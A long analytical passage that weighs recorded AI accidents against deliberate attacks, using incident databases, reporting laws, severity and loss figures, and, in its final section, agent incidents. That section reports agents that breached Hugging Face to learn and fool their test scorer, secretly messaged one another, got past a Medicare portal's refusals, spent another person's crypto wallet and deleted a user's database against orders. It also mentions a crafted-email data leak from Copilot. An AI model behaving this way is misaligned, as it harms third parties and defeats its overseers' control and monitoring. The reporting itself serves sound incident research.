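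Anthropic also gave Verizon data on 793 "threat actors" that had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one had sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. This one company's count for one year is half the AIID's total for incidents of every kind. Counting these actors as attack incidents would be a mistake, because someone can break Anthropic's rules without causing the harm or near miss required for inclusion in the AIID.

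The company reports are more useful as evidence of exposure. Analysts who study deliberate harm lack data on attempts, and a yearly count of attackers under a fixed definition would supply some. The count would still cover only the misuse a company had detected on its own service. It would miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer has no logs of their use.

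Companies also hold the best evidence about accidents, as OpenAI's figures on suicidal users show, but they seldom volunteer it for individual incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of 962 AIID incidents were tagged with a public response from the developer, the deployer or another party involved.

### How far outside counts can move the split

A rough calculation shows that the intentional share of incidents depends heavily on which missing records the count includes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative marks about half of the AIID's 1,600 incidents, or about 800, as intentional. Adding Charlotin's 2,184 court cases as accidents would cut that share to 21%. Then adding the FBI's 4,400 complaints about investment fraud that mention AI would raise it to 64%, and adding NHTSA's 1,558 crashes from 2024 and 2025 would lower it to 53%.

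None of those percentages is an estimate of the true share. The calculation counts a few incidents twice and treats each complaint as an incident, whereas the AIID may record a whole campaign as one incident. It also leaves out the many harms that have no separate count. But each added list covers its own kind of harm more completely than the AIID does, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the original 50%.

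The gaps in recorded accidents and attacks don't show a clear bias in either direction. The AIID seems to catch only a small fraction of both court errors and AI-assisted investment frauds, and an even smaller fraction of chatbot failures. To overturn the early majority, attacks would have to have been ten times less likely than accidents to be noticed in 2021, and nothing in this evidence suggests that they were. A 1.35-fold difference in the later data is quite possible.

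### What attracts reporters and editors

Databases are most likely to record incidents that are sudden and dramatic, obviously involve AI, and affect English-speaking people who can get public attention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and forces its developer to make a statement. Slow or scattered harm to poor people in a remote region is least likely to be recorded.

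This preference can favour either accidents or attacks. The self-driving cars and face recognition systems that often appeared in the AIID before 2023 were mostly involved in accidents. Hoffmann notes that misuse has driven much of the recent public debate, especially about generative AI, and this probably helps attacks get noticed. Some of the rise in the recorded share of attacks may therefore come from a change in what journalists find interesting.

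The ratio of other incidents to malicious ones fell from 10.5 in the count by Williams and Yampolskiy to 2.6 in the one by Gao and colleagues. For fashions in reporting to explain the whole drop, attacks would have had to become four times as likely to be recorded, relative to accidents. Cheap tools for cloning faces and voices spread over the same period, so a large part of the change is probably real. The AIID data alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

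Most contributors to the AI Incident Database come across incidents in their ordinary reading, though some set up alerts or use translation software to search sources in other languages. The database includes incidents from outside English-language news. In mid-November 2026, its home page featured a warning from Slovenia's medical chamber about a faked advertisement and a notice from the Japanese city of Toyooka about a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall. Nobody was injured in the bus crash, and it might have gone unrecorded if the city hadn't had to explain why it was suspending the service.

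### What reporting laws would change

Other industries record a much larger share of their incidents. In the United States, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Wei and Heim argue that AI may need several reporting channels too, because developers, users and victims each know about different incidents. They also warn that people are less willing to share mistakes with a regulator that can fine them.

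The European Union's AI Act will eventually require something similar for some systems. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems have to tell national authorities about serious incidents. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists what counts as serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
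- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm can count even if the AI system caused it indirectly, for instance by giving bad advice that a person followed. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 if someone died and 2 for the most serious incidents.

These duties have little to apply to yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. The postponed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systematic reporting is therefore unlikely before the end of 2027.

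Even then, some accidents will probably go unrecorded. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes one event. Their example is German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to each other and pushed prices up, although nobody had arranged it.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Two cases involving OpenAI have become public, one concerning its models' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

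The other case involved a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but did not say when it arrived or which article it came under. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode probably fell short of the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report doubtful cases.

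The US laws are narrower. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Both cover only a handful of leading AI developers and a few kinds of incident, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires the state to publish individual reports. The EU is not required to pool its reports or publish them either, although the AI Office will now receive some of them centrally, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since 2023, China has required companies to report illegal content from generative AI, a different kind of incident.

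If the EU published its Article 73 reports, they would add far more accidents than attacks. The reports cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, where most harm is unintended. The voice-cloning and image tools that scammers use mostly fall outside that category. The recorded share of accidents could then rise sharply in 2028 even if the real mix of incidents stayed the same.

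## Whether more incidents means more harm

Even a complete record of AI incidents would show only how many there had been, and Premise 4 is the step from that number to an amount of harm. The total harm from attacks or accidents is their number multiplied by their average harm, so the rarer kind can still do more harm. By the 2021 count, attacks would have done more harm overall if the average attack was more than 10.5 times as bad as the average accident. By Gao and colleagues' count, the threshold is 2.6 times. If the two kinds are about equally common, as the latest MIT labels suggest, which one does more harm depends entirely on the averages.

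A ratio of 10.5 may sound hard to reach, but individual records differ from one another by far more than that.

### One record, many victims

Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which 346 people died. In a tally, it counts the same as a delivery robot hitting a Chicago bus shelter. Hoffmann points out that some records describe a single documented harm, while others combine related events that journalists reported as one story. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a whole episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. This prevents double counting but hides how many people the episode affected.

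Incident counts leave out the scale of harm for both accidents and attacks. Arkansas's algorithm gave wrong care hours to more than 19% of the people in its home-care programme, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas after a testing company used flawed voice matching. Each counts as one case, as does a deepfake fraud of $25.6 million that Wei and Heim cite. A count of two accidents and one attack would be correct, but it wouldn't show which kind did more harm.

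*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* addresses this by having a language model estimate how many instances of a harm each matching AIID record covers. The model gives a lower and an upper figure for each record, and the analysts total the lower and upper figures separately.

| Harm | Earlier period: records | Instances | Later period: records | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
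| Chatbots failing users who mention suicide or self-harm | 2 (2024) | 2 | 12 (2025) | 10,014–110,025 |
| Deepfake investment scams | 13 (2024) | 13–1,101 | 21 (2025) | 23–970,166 |
| Wrongful arrests after a false face match | 6 (2022) | 6 | 6 (2024) | 15–71 |
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | 1 (2023–24) | 1 | 2 (2024–25) | 11–42 |

The jump in the first row comes almost entirely from two of the 12 records. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. A third record covers a warning from a psychologists' association about the chatbot service Character.AI. Three more report safety tests in which researchers, not vulnerable users, got chatbots to give dangerous answers. Only the other six describe an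 individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

The "12 incidents" are therefore six cases involving one person each, three tests and three stories about large groups. A similar search of the OECD's monitor found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the analysts removed duplicates and general stories.

For deepfake scams, the number of records rose by about 60% from one year to the next, while the upper estimate of victims rose nearly 900-fold. The true increase in victims could be almost anything in between. Uncertainty about the number of victims per record affects estimates of harm more than any plausible difference in the number of records.

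### Keeping only the severe incidents

Another approach is to discard minor incidents and compare accidents with attacks among the rest. CSET's annotators rated the severity of the 100 early incidents they labelled. The AI Incident Database lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. Somebody died in eight of the 100. CSET classed only four as deliberate or expected, so at least half of the fatal incidents were accidents or unclear.

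The ratings are rough. By CSET's definitions, an incident that kills anyone should be rated at least "severe", yet at most seven of the 100 incidents can have been rated that high. "Severe" also includes near misses, so an incident with that rating may not have harmed anyone.

The MIT tracker covers far more incidents. A language model summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates each harm in a separate step (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It doesn't see the original reports when rating, because their commentary had led to mistakes. In spot-checks of this early version, the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents.

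The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview* charts severe and catastrophic physical harm by intent, but the accompanying findings give no numbers for that split. The closest written result concerns incidents that did moderate or severe harm in several categories at once. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, malicious actors account for a significantly larger proportion of these incidents than they did five years ago. The total number of such incidents almost doubled between 2023 and 2024.

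This is some evidence that attacks are becoming more prominent among serious incidents as well as trivial ones, but it does not establish that they are the majority. Requiring harm in several categories may also favour attacks. A deepfake scam can cost its victim money, invade the privacy of the person it impersonates and spread malicious content, while a fatal car crash may score highly only for physical harm and so be excluded.

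Another weakness of applying a threshold to any single category is that the same rating may not mean the same amount of harm across categories, and Mylius does not claim that it does. A "severe" privacy violation and a "severe" injury have the same number on the scale, but nobody has established that they are equally bad.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's ratings for 1,498 incidents as they stood in June 2026. Malicious actors accounted for the most incidents, 567 (38%), followed by system failures and limitations with 314 (21%). For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 (negligible), only ten were given the top rating of 5, and the remaining 322 had other ratings. With only ten at the top, even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to about 3% of incidents like those 322, the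 errors alone could account for all ten.

Giudici and colleagues also rank kinds of harm by how unevenly their incidents are spread across severity levels, and suggest that the highest-ranking kinds may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm ranks first. But a kind of harm also scores highly if nearly all its incidents are negligible, and the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above that level. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean greater severity. For direct harm, their other measure, which rises as ratings become more severe, ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last. This second ranking is more useful for comparing how bad the incidents were.

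### Deaths and injuries

Since severity scores have these limits, it is safer to compare accidents and attacks one kind of harm at a time.

Vehicles supply the best data on physical accidents because companies must file crash reports with NHTSA. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, counts 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a driverless system was engaged during the 30 seconds before impact. According to the monitoring framework, most of the crashes reported for 2024 and 2025 involved property damage but no injury. The counts also don't establish fault. NHTSA analysts recorded what each vehicle was doing before the crash, and some vehicles had stopped. Espeland presents the figures as descriptive statistics and makes no claim about safety.

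Incident databases also leave out the crashes that driverless cars prevent, which have to be weighed against the ones they are involved in. Waymo reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If their rate is less than half the human rate, they have avoided more injury crashes than they have been involved in.

Waymo has a stake in the result, which covers only its own cars in the places it has chosen to operate. Its cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Waymo announced in February 2026 that they had passed 200 million driverless miles, according to the monitoring framework. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only two or three deaths over that distance. Still, nothing in these data suggests that driverless cars have increased the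 number of injuries.

Waymo's result does not carry over to driver assistance, which is a different technology. NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* defines these systems as ones that control speed and steering while the driver must stay fully engaged. Companies must report any crash involving such a system that kills someone or sends them to hospital, according to NHTSA, but the reports don't show how many miles people drove with the system on. Hoffmann describes dozens of incidents in the AIID involving cars with AI, some of them fatal. The crash counts can't show whether the same drivers would have crashed more or less often without assistance.

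Chatbots are the newer source of alleged deaths. Several families have sued over the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in a chatbot, in some cases over thousands of messages. The estimate of 4 million failed conversations in 2025 can't be used to work out how many people died, because it counts poor answers and there is no estimate of how often such answers led to self-harm. The lawsuits concern real deaths but may never establish whether a chatbot contributed to them. In January 2026 CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, and a settlement usually leaves the cause undecided. Chatbots could have caused a handful of deaths or a great many more.

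Wei and Heim mention cases in which people used AI to help plan attacks with explosives. These are few, and somebody who wants to build a bomb has other sources of instructions. But Hoffmann notes that Ukraine's and Israel's recent conflicts have reportedly involved AI-enabled weapons or targeting, which count as harm by design. If everyone killed with the help of such systems were included, deliberate harm might be far ahead. Outside war, accidents have probably killed more people than attacks, and the two Boeing crashes account for a large part of the total.

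### Money

The best official figures on financial losses cover only crime. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, identified AI-related fraud separately for the first time. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the centre that year. For comparison, the FBI's *IC3 Brochure* gives losses of $929 million for romance and confidence fraud and $3 billion for business email compromise, in which criminals get into or imitate a company's email to redirect payments.

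The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud made up about 4,400 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, or 20%, but accounted for $632 million, or 71% of their losses. Its average loss was about $144,000 per complaint, compared with less than $15,000 for the rest. A simple count would give every complaint equal weight.

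The $893 million could be far too low, because it excludes losses of victims who never complained or didn't know that AI was involved. Cryptocurrency investment frauds of the type the FBI associates with AI-generated media cost victims $7.28 billion in the same year. If scammers used AI in all of them, AI-linked losses from investment fraud would be more than 11 times the amount recorded for that category.

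It could also overstate the losses AI added, because a complaint to the FBI can mention AI without AI having caused the loss. Criminals ran investment and romance scams long before they could clone a voice, and some of these victims would have lost the same money to an ordinary phone call.

The figure has no counterpart for accidents, since nobody files a police complaint when a company's own software causes an expensive error. Accidental losses end up in repair bills, refunds, insurance claims and settlements, many of them private. Attacks therefore account for more of the losses that can be traced to AI in official statistics, but the total for accidents is unknown and shouldn't be assumed to be small.

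### Sexual images and lost rights

Most of the harm from AI-generated sexual images is clearly deliberate. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving nudify apps, too many to describe individually, and the victims were overwhelmingly women and girls. The monitoring framework recommends measuring this harm with population surveys, because it is now common enough for a survey to detect. When a harm is this common, the number of news stories depends more on editors' willingness to keep covering it than on the number of victims.

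Accidental harm to people's dignity happens too. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, an example used in *Whose Risks Count?* The tracker's ratings for toxic and malicious content have become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer negligible cases each year. But that category includes both a chatbot's unprompted abuse and a student's fake nude of a classmate, so the trend can't be attributed to attackers alone.

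Accidents predominate when people wrongly lose their liberty, benefits or legal status, partly because public agencies apply the same software to everybody in a programme. American courts used an algorithm called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and judges consulted its scores when they set bail and sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people and found that the algorithm had wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. After one defendant won a shorter sentence on appeal, the judge admitted that the score had influenced the original decision. Hoffmann concludes that COMPAS probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions in two years.

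Some of these harms don't come from a single wrong decision that could be counted. NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is only supposed to inform doctors. Many American states require doctors to consult it, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who feared losing their licences relied heavily on the scores and prescribed less, and some people with chronic pain could no longer get the medicine they needed.

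Attackers can also deprive people of rights by exploiting automated decisions. Hoffmann describes trolls who mass-reported TikTok posts by members of minority groups so that the platform's software would remove the posts. But in examples of this kind, the attacks affect individual accounts, while the worst accidents affect whole populations of claimants, defendants or migrants.

Accidents thus probably lead in deaths outside war and in lost rights, while attacks lead in sexual abuse and in recorded financial losses. Whether accidents do more harm overall depends on how these harms are weighed against each other, such as how many wrongly cancelled visas are as bad as a $25.6 million fraud. Incident data can't determine this, so people who weigh liberty and fraud differently could accept every number above and still disagree about which kind of incident is worse.

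### Rare losses that dominate the total

Even for a single kind of harm with a common unit, such as money, the average can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 90 are accidents and 10 are attacks. Every accident costs 1 unit, for a total of 90. The cost of an attack varies and follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities such as wealth, where a few very large values account for much of the total. The smallest possible cost is 1 unit, and the probability that an attack costs more than x units is

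$$P(X > x) = x^{-1.1}$$

The exponent, 1.1, controls how quickly large losses become rare. A lower exponent gives the distribution a heavier tail, which makes very large losses more likely. Setting the probability to one half gives a median loss of 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9 units, so half of all attacks cause less loss than two accidents. The mean is the exponent divided by the exponent minus one, or 1.1/0.1, which is 11 units. Ten attacks therefore have an expected total loss of 110 units, more than the 90 accidents combined.

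This would usually not be visible in a small sample. The median total for ten attacks is only about 35 units, because the mean depends on rare, very damaging attacks that a sample of ten will usually miss. Over a very large number of attacks, the most damaging 1% would account for about two-thirds of the losses. In nearly nine samples out of ten, the attacks would cause smaller losses than the accidents. An analyst who added up the recorded losses would therefore usually conclude that accidents were the bigger problem, even though attacks would cause more loss in the long run.

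The example also shows that such a conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. If the exponent were 1.125 instead of 1.1, the mean would be 9 and the two totals would be equal. At 1.2, the expected total for the attacks would be only 60. With ten attacks, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about 0.35, far too large to distinguish these cases. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1.125 with 95% confidence would take more than 7,000 independent attacks with accurately recorded losses, several times the number of incidents of all kinds in the AIID.

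Real losses also have a ceiling, because the amount of money that can be stolen is finite. If no attack could cause a loss of more than 1,000 units, the expected total from attacks would fall from 110 to about 60, and accidents would again cause more total harm. Only one attack in 2,000 would reach that ceiling. The answer can therefore depend on events so rare that no database of this size is likely to contain one.

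### Whether attacks have the heavier tail

There is good reason to expect very large losses from attacks, because an attacker can choose the richest target and repeat a method that works, while malfunctions happen at random. The $25.6 million deepfake fraud was about 640 times the average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints. Insurers already worry about very large losses from ordinary cybercrime. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), which examines whether loss distributions with such extremes are plausible for cyber insurance, cites one cyberattack on the software supplier CDK that cost car dealers $1.02 billion.

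Accidents vary widely in how much harm they do, although the simple arithmetic above was based on their being about equal. Most accidents in the AIID are small, but one killed 346 people. An error in shared software can harm many people at once, as the errors in Arkansas did, and more companies now build their products on the same few general-purpose models.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines what would happen if one of these models failed. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because the premiums of the many without claims can then pay for the few with them. When a shared model fails, the losses are not independent, since every customer that relies on it can have a claim at the same moment. The largest possible loss has no fixed limit while the number of customers keeps growing, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover it. Such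 a failure can be random, with no attacker involved, and customers can do little to cause or prevent it.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes an undramatic kind of shared failure, in which an update makes a model worse, so that it uses more computation on each task for all its users. Each user may lose only a little, but they all lose it at the same time. The record of AI catastrophes is too short to estimate how strongly such losses are correlated, so analysts have to rely on comparisons with cloud outages, faulty software components and earlier model updates that went wrong. These comparisons may be poor, since a subtly worse model may take longer to notice than a cloud outage, which is obvious within minutes.

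The trend in recent losses does not favour one side either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses from a single incident are rising, as people use AI for more consequential work. Its examples of larger losses to come are wrongful-death suits and claims that AI systems practised law without a licence. Most of the harm alleged in such cases is unintended. The paper warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control the worst cases. One claim could then exceed everything else in an insurer's portfolio, and selling more policies would increase risk faster than premium income.

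Car dealers across the industry lost money in the attack on CDK because they depended on one supplier, and a bad software update at that supplier could also have stopped their work. This suggests that the worst accident and the worst attack may both become more damaging as more organisations rely on the same few AI models. There are too few loss figures to show which of the two is worse, and the number of incidents of each kind is not evidence either way.

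## When an AI agent does the damage

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into an Australian government portal and another technology company's systems without permission. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not want them to. Because agents act through tools and accounts, they can do things that would probably be crimes if a person did them. This creates a new difficulty in sorting incidents into accidents and attacks, as premise 1 requires. With Naver and Uber, the difficulty was establishing what people had intended or knowingly risked. Here that is fairly clear, but it is an open question whether the agent's own aim should count.

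### Attacks and failures in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for AI agents, and it held 487 records by 5 September 2026. They left out deepfakes, which account for much of the recent rise in attacks in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and most software that decides who is eligible for something, which is a common source of accidents. The registry's split between attacks and accidents therefore can't be used to check the AIID's.

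Of the 487 records, 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 92 of these attacks harmed a real party. Failures that no adversary set off make up 92 records, and 87 of them did harm. The remaining 285 records are disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations, and only five of those did harm. In one demonstration, in June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. The record counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

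Counting every disclosure and demonstration as an attack would give 395 attacks and 92 accidents. Among records with realised harm, the two are nearly equal in number, and which is more common changes twice as the set of records narrows.

| Records with realised harm | Attacks | Failures with no adversary | Attacks as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 92 | 87 | 51% |
| Records in which an agent acted | 44 | 77 | 36% |
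| Records in which a generative AI agent acted | 44 | 34 | 56% |

The second row has to be calculated, because Kumar and colleagues do not report the comparison. An agent itself acted in 380 records, and 124 of those involved harm. Of the 124, 77 were failures without an adversary, three were disclosures or demonstrations, and the remaining 44 were attacks. The row leaves out 48 attacks in which the AI was only the target, or a person did the damage by acting on its output.

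Restricting the count to generative AI then removes 43 accidents, all involving self-driving vehicles or other physical machines, and no attacks. So whether accidents or attacks are more common among incidents involving agents depends on whether driverless cars count as agents.

If the records were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of attacks would be 44% to 59% in the first row, 28% to 45% in the second and 45% to 67% in the third. Only the second interval excludes 50%. These intervals are too narrow, because a few publishers supply many of the records.

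Kumar and colleagues say their figures should not be read as failure rates. They don't know how many agents were running or how many tasks went well, and people seldom report safeguards that work. For instance, the fact that 87 of 92 cases were harmful doesn't show that 95% of agent failures do harm, because a failure that hurts nobody rarely becomes public.

They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree. The commercial interest doesn't obviously favour either column of the table, because a company can sell protection against both hackers and misbehaving agents. The paper itself argues that security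 tests pay too little attention to failures without an adversary. Its example is InjecAgent, a test in which an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in began during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. For the test, OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

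Those figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which is far more evidence of motive than most incident records contain. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information. They also had so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

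The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

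OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead gives the search for solutions online as a primary driver. But it also states that most agents already had the right answer, and that many kept going because they were worried about the scorer. METR's explanation fits those details better. Damage to Hugging Face was not the goal in either account.

Some of the agents recognized in their reasoning that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. A second hesitated over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

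The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The agents also got into a customer's application on a second platform, Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

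People at OpenAI missed chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the message board's significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced earlier attempts to cheat. Its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). These failures may amount to negligence, but they are not evidence that anyone intended the break-in.

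Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It referred to an "attacker", assumed that someone was using an AI system against it, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. A researcher who classifies incidents by human intent would have recorded the same intrusion as an attack after the first announcement and as an accident after the second.

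### Medicare and the 19 published cases

On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. At first it used a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in the ordinary way. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in a quote in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and found a way around the blocks.

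The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government was angrier about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI noticed the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. A government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is suited to such agents.

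OpenAI now publishes cases of "misalignment", in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It had published 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The incidents happened between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later.

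In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently flag the behavior, and it marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. In its reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

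Other cases are much milder. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that correctly answered a question about the size of lakes and, when asked for a source, uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. OpenAI warns that its published reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. They also don't show how often misalignment causes harm, and the lake incident probably wouldn't meet the AIID's requirement of real harm or a credible near miss.

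Earlier failures by agents look more like ordinary malfunctions. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted its user's live company database, although the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The harm to the user may well have been greater than in the Medicare case, since real data was lost. But the Replit agent already had access to the database and was working on a task the user had given it, whereas the Medicare agent got past a stranger's defences to obtain something.

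Some break-ins are also closer to mistakes. In an Anthropic test in July 2026, a research version of Claude failed to reach the fictional company it was supposed to hack. According to the AI Incident Database, it then compromised a real company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI. A testing partner mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access, and they broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. As far as one can tell, the agents in both cases thought that hacking was their task.

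### Three ways to classify such cases

In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the OECD's monitor classified the July break-in as both an accident and an attack, stating that a malfunction "directly led to a cyberattack". That description is reasonable, but anyone counting accidents and attacks separately has to choose one category for the incident.

The break-in counts as an accident under the usual definition, since no person was aiming at the harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the word for such events, as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports. A company has an obvious interest in the gentler word, but a better reason to use it is that it directs attention to the people who can prevent a repeat. There was no criminal behind the agents to arrest, and OpenAI's remedies were those of a manufacturer with a faulty product: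 better isolation of tests, changes to training and closer monitoring. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, notes that under existing law unauthorised access is illegal only if a human defendant gained it intentionally or knowingly.

Calling the break-in an "accident" puts it in the same class as Arkansas's care algorithm, but that algorithm never looked for another route when somebody blocked it. Testing for ordinary faults may miss a system that adapts to safeguards. The agents also did more than carry out a badly worded order. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges the view that OpenAI botched its test environment, but argues that treating the event as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses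 the point.

Someone at Hugging Face would have good grounds to call the break-in an attack. The company had to detect an intruder, shut it out and work out what it had taken, whether or not the intruder was human. In *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, while stating that no human directed it. The label doesn't require a theory of machine minds, because the agents tried one route after another towards the same end, which is enough to call their behaviour goal-directed.

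This label can apply even though the agents wanted a test score and not to hurt Hugging Face. A burglar usually wants money, and few people would call a burglary an accident because the broken window was incidental. A more serious problem is that the number of attacks would no longer measure human malice. It could rise because more people had taken up fraud or because one company had trained a model badly, and checking customers for criminal intent would not prevent the second. The label could also cover almost any agent failure, since almost every agent is pursuing some goal when it fails, including the one that deleted the Replit user's database.

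The MIT labels can classify the same event as either intentional or a system failure, depending on which field a researcher uses. Under their broad definition of "intentional", the Hugging Face break-in could be an intentional act by an AI. But the scheme also has a heading for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, which it places under system failures, not malicious actors.

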